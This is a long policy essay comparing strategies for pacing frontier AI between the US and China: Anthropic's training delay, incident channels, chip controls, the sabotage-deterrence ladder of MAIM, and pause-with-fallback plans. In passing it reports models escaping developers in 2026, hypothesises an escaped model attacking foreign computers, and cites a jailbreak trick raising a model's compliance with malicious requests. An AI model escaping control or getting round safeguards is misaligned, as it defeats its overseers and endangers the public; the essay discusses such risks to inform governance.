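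American politicians were mostly unwilling to limit AI. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Trump compared critics of AI to "very negative forces" and said he wanted to stay ahead of China (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

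In his Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) makes the fullest case that a freeze would benefit China. He relies on Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, who argues that a country that fell behind in missiles could always build more, but one that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because the leader can use its AI to build better AI.

If leads already compounded in this way, the American lead should be growing. Amodei puts it at six to twelve months at most, and Chinese experts Qi interviewed think it is shrinking. Brose may still be right about the next few years. If he is, his argument also supports Amodei's, because a process fast enough to leave a rival permanently behind would give engineers very little time to notice a mistake.

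Beijing saw the same essay as an attack. In it, Amodei had also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling. China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese observer of technology policy, complained that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation but wants to widen the American lead in the meantime. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

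Amodei's plan can't both give China the lead and keep it in second place. The Chinese critics are closer to what Amodei wrote, which is that coordinated pacing would provide more time without sacrificing the American lead. The charge that the plan would give China the lead would be fairer if Amodei had proposed that one country slow down alone for a long time, but he doesn't propose that.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

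On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first large stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Roger Dearnaley, a reader of the announcement, thought it mattered as much that the company was moving a significant number of researchers to safety work.

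Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also about 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities across the whole field by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and its competitors don't have to wait.

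Anthropic still lost something by delaying, although nobody had forced it to delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, an expected loss of 1.5% was enough to keep a profit-maximising company racing. Anthropic may expect its reputation to benefit in return. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, so that those companies copy the practices. If that works, companies have a selfish reason for restraint, which cautious advocates should prefer to a noble one. This incentive probably works better for safety tests than for long delays, which cost more and please fewer customers.

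Outsiders can only partly check the delay. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, whose access would probably let them confirm that no large training run had started. Their job is to verify and report, and the company remains free to change its mind. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

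Anthropic has accepted this point. It earlier suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. All the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, doubted that the company meant it. The November delay is only slight evidence against his view, because a company that wanted to keep going at nearly full speed could also have accepted a delay of six weeks. Fudan University describes a similar proposal, in which laboratories in several countries would stop together, because one that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims.

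The White House has taken up some of these ideas. According to Amodei, the voluntary accord that technology executives made with Trump in September advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. On 3 December Reuters reported that six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due in January. Auditors could make the companies' claims easier to believe, but auditing a company's controls doesn't limit how fast it develops AI.

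Sceptics can stress that companies have slowed down only briefly, voluntarily, and by amounts that hardly changed the race. Advocates have gained one useful example, a leading company that accepted a disadvantage and let evaluators in before its competitors had agreed to do the same. Whether the others will follow is still unknown, and their leaders' supportive statements in September are weak evidence that they will.

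### Washington and Beijing, from Paris to Shenzhen

The Trump administration at first rejected the idea of limiting AI. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, which was not binding. China signed it. That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

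A year later, American officials were discussing AI risks with China while Trump kept rejecting guardrails in public, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). She calls this the two countries' first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that by mid-September concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting. At the White House on 24 September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

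Two days later both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also promised that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name doesn't limit the talks to systems far beyond human ability.

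An incident channel suits governments that distrust each other. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, both sides would benefit from knowing quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. But a government can also use the channel to lie, and it doesn't limit what anybody builds.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Neither side is committed to anything until they say what the guardrails are.

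Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described the understanding on military AI in a television interview the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. These promises differ greatly. A rule about any military decision would forbid a drone whose communications are jammed to choose its own target. Under a rule only about launching major operations, a general could order an offensive and leave every later decision to machines.

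When they met in November 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise, that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting, so each could at least cite the other's account.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

Chinese official writing takes the danger of losing control more seriously than Beijing's reaction to Amodei would suggest. Qing Yuan (2026) writes in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that AI could develop unintended goals and might even threaten human survival. The article appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the journal of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Two months earlier, Beijing had seen the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke (2026) in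 *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*.

The Party can evidently accept much of Amodei's diagnosis when it isn't tied to the export controls he supports. In the article, Qing Yuan blames unnamed countries for repeatedly restricting exports and forming small clubs outside the UN, and says the resulting loss of trust between great powers has held up work on military AI and joint risk assessment.

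A second *Qiushi* article, published on 27 November 2026, sets out remedies. It says AI should remain under human control at all times and calls for firm safety red lines, but it recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It leaves limits on autonomous weapons to long-term dialogue. It doesn't propose a cap on training or foreign inspections, and it insists that each country has the right to choose how it regulates AI. It also doesn't mention the military understanding that Bessent had described a week earlier. That omission may mean little, because the article mostly develops themes from the first one.

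On the day the first article appeared, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Both governments say humans should stay in control of AI, but they disagree on nearly everything that would follow from that. American officials present chip controls as part of safety, while *Qiushi* presents them as a reason safety cooperation has stalled.

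| Step | Where the governments stated it | What a rival could check | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel (September) | Announcements by both | Whether the other side answers | None announced |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue (September) | White House announcement | Whether the meetings happen | None announced |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Press reports of the meeting | Nothing until someone defines them | None announced |
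| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent's interview | Almost nothing, since the software is hidden | None announced |
| American chip restrictions (November) | Commerce Department measures | Which chips China can still buy or rent | Binding under American law |

The only binding measure in the table is one that Washington aimed at Beijing.

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). An agreement built on conservative assumptions would have to outlast both men's time in office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

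### Who signs, and who holds back

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, while Google and Meta did not. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they accept no deadlines or common limits, so their signatures are little evidence of whether they would accept a real restriction. The United States and China had already agreed between themselves on a channel for incidents, so they may object to the forum more than to the content.

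Talks between the United States and China have moved quickly, from Vance's speech to an incident channel in nineteen months. Advocates can fairly cite this against anyone who thinks such rivals cannot even discuss AI risks. Sceptics can reply that neither government has given up anything. The clearest unilateral restraint has come from companies, in OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident and in Anthropic's delay and waiting period. Anthropic's restraint comes closest to being verified because it has embedded evaluators, but they work inside one company and don't answer to its rivals. There has been no verified restraint on AI between the two governments. An easier test will come the next time a model escapes, when one government will either notify the other through the new channel or leave it to learn of the escape from the press.

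## Whether racing and deterrence rest on safer assumptions

If Washington and Beijing never agree to limit AI, each will still have to respond to the other's progress. Some critics of agreements want the United States to reach superintelligence first, and some want it to keep advanced chips away from China. Others would threaten to sabotage any project that went too far. Advocates of agreements often reply that these policies are the naive ones. A fair way to test that reply is to judge these policies under the same six conservative assumptions as the treaties.

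### What winning the race requires

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, to acquire AGI. For such a programme to make the United States safer, at least five things would have to go right:

- The United States gets there first, with a lead long enough to matter.
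- Its rivals don't steal the results.
- They don't attack or sabotage the project either.
- The engineers can control what they have built.
- Whoever commands the system uses it well, at home as well as abroad.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of these has an 80% chance of going right if the ones before it have. The chance that all five go right is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

The lead may be the weakest of the five assumptions. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, puts the American lead at about four to eight months. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what a country would do with even a year or two before China caught up. If it did nothing special, it would have gained only that year or two from the race. To make the lead permanent, it would have to stop China from finishing its own system, possibly by force, and advocates of racing seldom explain how.

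Secrets are also hard to keep. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres rely on key components made in China, that Chinese agents could compromise many of these for spying or sabotage, and that replacing them would take years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adds that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Expelling them would send their talent abroad, but a sealed project is nearly impossible while they stay.

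### The trap in the racers' own premises

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman set out the conditions under which superintelligence would give its first owner the decisive military advantage that racers expect. The advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because otherwise a weaker country could still threaten to destroy American cities.

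A nuclear-armed rival that felt threatened by the project might launch a limited attack on data centres or chip factories before the system was ready, betting that the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war over them. Such an attack would be more likely if good security kept the rival's spies out of the project. If they could get in, the rival might copy the work instead, and the United States would lose the lead it was racing for.

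Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not try to stop a US project to build superintelligence. The rival might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no one to race against. The United States might hide the project, but that is unlikely given its size. Or the rival might think it could win the race itself, but a race that close would leave nobody time for safety work.

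A sudden jump in AI ability would also make the systems harder to control. Methods that worked on weaker systems might fail, and engineers would have little time to invent new ones. Even if they succeeded, concentrating so much power in a few people would conflict with the aim of defending democracy.

Racing to superintelligence is probably less self-defeating than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Spies might steal enough to reduce the leader's advantage without erasing it, and a rival alarmed by that advantage might still be too afraid of retaliation to strike. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, but it let China test a bomb in 1964.

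Their case for cooperation is also sensitive to the numbers assumed. In the payoffs they use for illustration, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. But they describe a government on the verge of superintelligence that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build the system if it doesn't. If it thinks both outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. An agreement would change that decision only if it convinced the government that the chance of China building the system was below 10%. They say an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect, which is true with their illustrative payoffs but not in this example.

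Katzke and Futerman also expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI. They rely on work on dual-use technology by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who are less hopeful. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike and depend on each other. They would prefer a cartel of leading states and companies to enforce standards that make military systems recognisable. Katzke and Futerman accept this pessimism about AI in general, so their expectation depends on superintelligence projects staying large and separate from the rest of the economy.

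### The best answers for racing

The most serious answer is that losing the race to an authoritarian government could be almost as bad as losing control of AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that dictators have always needed people to watch and punish others, and that powerful AI may remove that need. Citizens could then find it much harder to bring down a bad government. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by China would be worse than one dominated by a democratic United States, but they doubt that the United States would still be democratic after winning.

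Anthropic also contends that a close race is the most dangerous kind, because neither side can take the time to be careful, and that a lead of 12 to 24 months would make caution possible. Anthropic has some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

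This argument largely avoids the trap, because Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and describes a continuing contest. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish seeking a general technological advantage from racing to superintelligence. But a long lead makes anyone safer only if the leader uses it to improve safety. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project says it doesn't expect the winner to have much of a lead, or to slow down unless forced to. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small piece of evidence that a leader might slow down voluntarily.

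AI companies also stand to gain from the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement from January 2025 in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump that America "must win the AI war". The companies' motives are a reason to check their evidence, but a Chinese victory could still be dangerous.

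Another answer is that the technical risk may be small. If developers can control superintelligence, as Amodei believes they can, much of the case against racing goes away. The remaining danger is that a rival attacks first. But James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, doubts that even very advanced AI could guarantee a first strike that destroyed every enemy nuclear weapon. Nobody could rehearse such an attack, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep its systems off any network. If he is right, China has less reason to attack an American project, but the United States also gains less by winning the race.

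Sarah Kreps goes further in the collection, suggesting that a faster, more open race might be safer. She thinks governments are most likely to miscalculate in the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what the other side has. Miles Brundage replies that competition already makes companies cut corners and that the consequences get worse as models improve. The escapes of unreleased models in 2026 support Brundage. Kreps's race would also have to be transparent, but secrecy is one of the main things racers want.

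Racing depends less than a treaty on overcoming domestic resistance, because it gives AI companies what they want and doesn't need 67 votes in the Senate. Its greatest weakness is the risk of misjudgement. A government has to estimate its lead, its security and its engineers' control of the system, and it will hear about all three mainly from people who want to keep racing.

### How much chip denial can achieve

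Denying chips to China requires no Chinese goodwill, and the figures appear to support it. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study projecting that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

So far this has not produced a comparable lead in models. In August 2026 Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rated the United States and its allies dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing but level with China in AI models. Anthropic still sees an American lead of at least several months. It blames the lack of a larger lead on loopholes in the controls and on distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make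 America Lose The Race With China* adds that most advances in training methods soon spread to the other country or get stolen. Stricter customs checks would reduce smuggling but wouldn't prevent distillation or the copying of training methods.

The advantage will probably also shrink over time. Dodge and Hochberg's sources estimate that the chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, which would leave 50% to 71% of the advantage after five years. That may be enough if the decisive models arrive soon, but a slower contest would give China time to build its own supply chain. Denial also depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands continuing to cooperate, and on American presidents refusing sales that Nvidia wants to make.

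Denying China chips need not rule out an agreement if the United States would lift the restrictions in exchange for one. Anthropic thinks safety talks have the best prospects while the United States is far ahead. *Qiushi* blames export restrictions for the lack of trust that holds such talks up. Both could be right. China might accept inspectors in return for chips, but it would gain nothing by signing if the United States intended to withhold them regardless.

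According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many policymakers and think tanks treat the contest as zero-sum, with victory going to whoever first gets something like AGI. People who believe this will be very reluctant to sell chips to China on any terms. Chinese officials who come to believe it will see a refusal to sell them chips as an attempt to defeat their country permanently, which is the kind of threat that Katzke and Futerman expect governments to answer with sabotage or war.

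Denying China chips could still make a later agreement easier to check, because inspectors would have fewer unrecorded chips to find there when a treaty begins. The AI Futures Project recommends limiting this hidden computing power early for that reason, though it also wants an agreement.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues reject both a race for monopoly and a voluntary moratorium. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors are Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who had paid for the advertisement two months earlier. They agree with Katzke and Futerman that an American Manhattan Project would provoke an attack. They also agree with sceptics of arms control that a moratorium would be ineffective, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it and no one can reliably check on them.

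*Superintelligence Strategy* is most concerned with deterring any state from handing AI research over entirely to AI systems. It gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. The paper argues that the state would probably lose control of the result, and that if it didn't, it might dominate everyone else. Rival states would have reason to stop it in either case.

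They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A worried government could move up a ladder of responses:

1. Spy on the project through its staff's phones and messages.
2. Secretly damage it, by having insiders tamper with the training data or hackers make the chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack its cooling systems or power stations with software.
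4. Bomb the data centre.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Each government expects such attacks if it goes too far, so none does. They argue that building data centres underground wouldn't help much, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage it in the meantime. They think this is already the default situation and governments only need to recognise it.

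The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because mutual assured destruction requires a government to attack only after it has been attacked, while MAIM requires it to attack first, based on what it thinks a rival's unfinished software will become. It therefore needs to see its rival's projects clearly and tell dangerous ones from harmless ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 100 large AI projects are real bids for superintelligence, and that spies flag 90% of the real bids and 10% of the harmless projects. They will flag nine of each, so half of any attacks will hit ordinary businesses.

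Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem, and their remedies look a lot like arms control. They want governments to make the ladder common knowledge, build data centres away from cities and agree not to fortify them. They also want inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site is creating forbidden models, and switches that would let states shut down projects jointly. Threats of sabotage would give each government a reason to accept all this. The threats may well make a treaty easier to enforce, but governments would still have to define violations and check for them.

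*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly concludes that stability would require each side to have enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage the other. The precedents it cites include Allied sabotage of the German atomic programme and American cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes, though North Korea still built a bomb. None of these precedents shows one nuclear superpower sabotaging another without serious consequences.

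*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents deterrence as a promising alternative to a race but raises a concern about what happens as defences improve. If developers learn to keep out hackers and saboteurs, missiles will be the only credible threat left, and governments will have to choose between accepting a rival's superintelligence and risking a war.

Better algorithms would also reduce the hardware needed for training, leaving a smaller target to attack, just as they would make hidden training runs harder to find under a treaty. And bombing a data centre wouldn't destroy copies of the model weights stored elsewhere.

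Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection on AGI, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Even if Fearon is right that AI can't defeat a nuclear power, a leader who believes it can may still attack. Mueller also thinks it would be hard to deter covert attacks with threats of punishment, because the victim may not know whom to punish. If a training run fails, the cause might be Chinese hackers or an ordinary bug.

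MAIM is fairly well suited to a world of selfish, suspicious governments and no world authority, because it works through fear. But it relies heavily on good judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous AI would have to stay in the hands of rational actors.

### Pausing with a fallback

The AI Futures Project would seek an agreement, but its plan does not depend on getting one. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume work "as slowly as possible without losing to China" and look for ways to slow China down too.

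This answers part of the charge of naivety. A country that makes no promise until it has a deal can't lose because a rival breaks a promise, and the United States has a plan if China refuses to negotiate. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. That is longer than the size of the American lead suggests, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models that slowing the United States would slow China too. American companies could also use the time to improve their security, so that China couldn't steal the next generation of models as soon as they existed.

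The pause would also be a convincing signal by Glaser's test, since a government bent on domination would be very reluctant to give up months of its lead. Beijing dismissed the American executives' calls for a slowdown, but it would have more trouble dismissing idle training clusters.

If the talks failed, regulators could still hold development back. One of the project's options would make companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for improving their models. In the project's example, a full-speed race has a 75% chance of ending with AI permanently in control, and careful regulation while staying ahead of China reduces this to about 40%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how bad the project thinks even the fallback could be. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years,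 far longer than the American lead.

The fallback could weaken the deal. China could keep talks going while it caught up, and if that took a year, six months of talks would use up about half of the available time. Washington could set a deadline, but Beijing might wait to see whether the Americans meant it.

A safer fallback also makes a deal less urgent. In the earlier catastrophe model, an all-out race with a 10% chance of disaster was worth −5.5 to each side and mutual restraint was worth 4. If both sides raced slowly enough to halve that chance, the race would be worth −0.25, and the benefit of a deal would fall from 9.5 to 4.25. American companies that wanted to resume work would also have strong reason to insist that the talks had failed.

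A country that wants to be able to resume has to keep its chips, engineers and unpublished ideas ready, and a suspicious rival may see this as preparation for a breakout. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that if an agreement collapsed, a large stock of chips that had not been used to improve AI could make progress extremely fast. In *AI 2040*, its scenario of a successful deal, the two countries agree in 2029, make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040.

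To deter withdrawal, the plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the chips the other had added under the deal, for example with remote switches. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of MAIM, and as with MAIM, someone could trigger it by mistake. Open research adds another risk, because dozens of companies would have caught up by the time the deal broke down, so there might be many more racers than before.

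### Comparing what the policies assume

The table adds a verified ban, so that readers can compare it with the alternatives.

| Policy | Assumption about rivals, and the result if it fails | Assumption about AI, and the result if it fails | Assumption about leaders, and the result if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the race | They can't catch up, steal the system or stop the project. Otherwise the lead disappears or a war starts. | Its makers can control it, and it gives a lasting advantage. Otherwise everyone may die, or the winner gains little. | They judge their own safety work correctly and use their power well. Otherwise they release a dangerous system or rule with it. |
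| Deny chips | They can't make, smuggle or rent enough chips. Otherwise they catch up and trust the United States even less. | It keeps needing huge numbers of advanced chips. Otherwise denial stops mattering. | They and their allies keep refusing profitable sales. Otherwise the controls leak. |
| Threaten sabotage | They fear attacks enough to stop. Otherwise they finish the project or fight back. | Dangerous projects are easy to find and recognise. Otherwise attacks miss them or hit harmless ones. | They read warnings correctly and keep attacks limited. Otherwise a false alarm may start a war. |
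| Pause, negotiate, resume if necessary | They can't overtake during the pause. Otherwise the United States resumes from behind. | Going slowly makes it much safer. Otherwise the fallback ends almost as badly as a race. | They can tell when talks have failed. Otherwise they give up too early or wait too long. |
| Verified ban | They prefer mutual restraint, or expect others to catch and punish cheating in time. Otherwise one of them breaks out. | It is very dangerous, and building it takes resources that inspectors can see. Otherwise the world gives up great benefits for little, or a small group builds it. | They sign, enforce the ban and stay in it. Otherwise there is no ban, or it collapses. |

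The advocates' reply works best against critics who say the United States must race because it can't rely on China. Racing relies on China too, because it succeeds only if Beijing doesn't attack or steal the results. The reply also works against anyone who presents sabotage as a simple substitute for inspections.

This reply works less well against people who think that engineers can control superintelligence, or that a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction. They can accept that a race is dangerous and still prefer it. The reply shows only that every option is risky, so advocates still have to argue about how large each risk is. The 33% calculation for the race also applies to a ban. Governments have to sign the ban, ratify it, detect cheating, punish cheating and remain in the agreement. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance of success, the ban also works about a third of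 the time.

If a ban fails, there may still be time to try another policy, unless someone who broke the ban has already gained a decisive lead. Nobody could recover from a race that ended with an uncontrolled superintelligence. This difference favours trying restraint first if the technical risk is substantial, but it doesn't settle how long to keep trying while a rival catches up.

There has also been little direct comparison of the policies. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, complains that nobody has publicly worked through the rival plans in a scenario nearly as detailed as *AI 2040*. He helped write that scenario, but his complaint seems fair. Defenders of racing could start with a scenario that describes the first year after they win.
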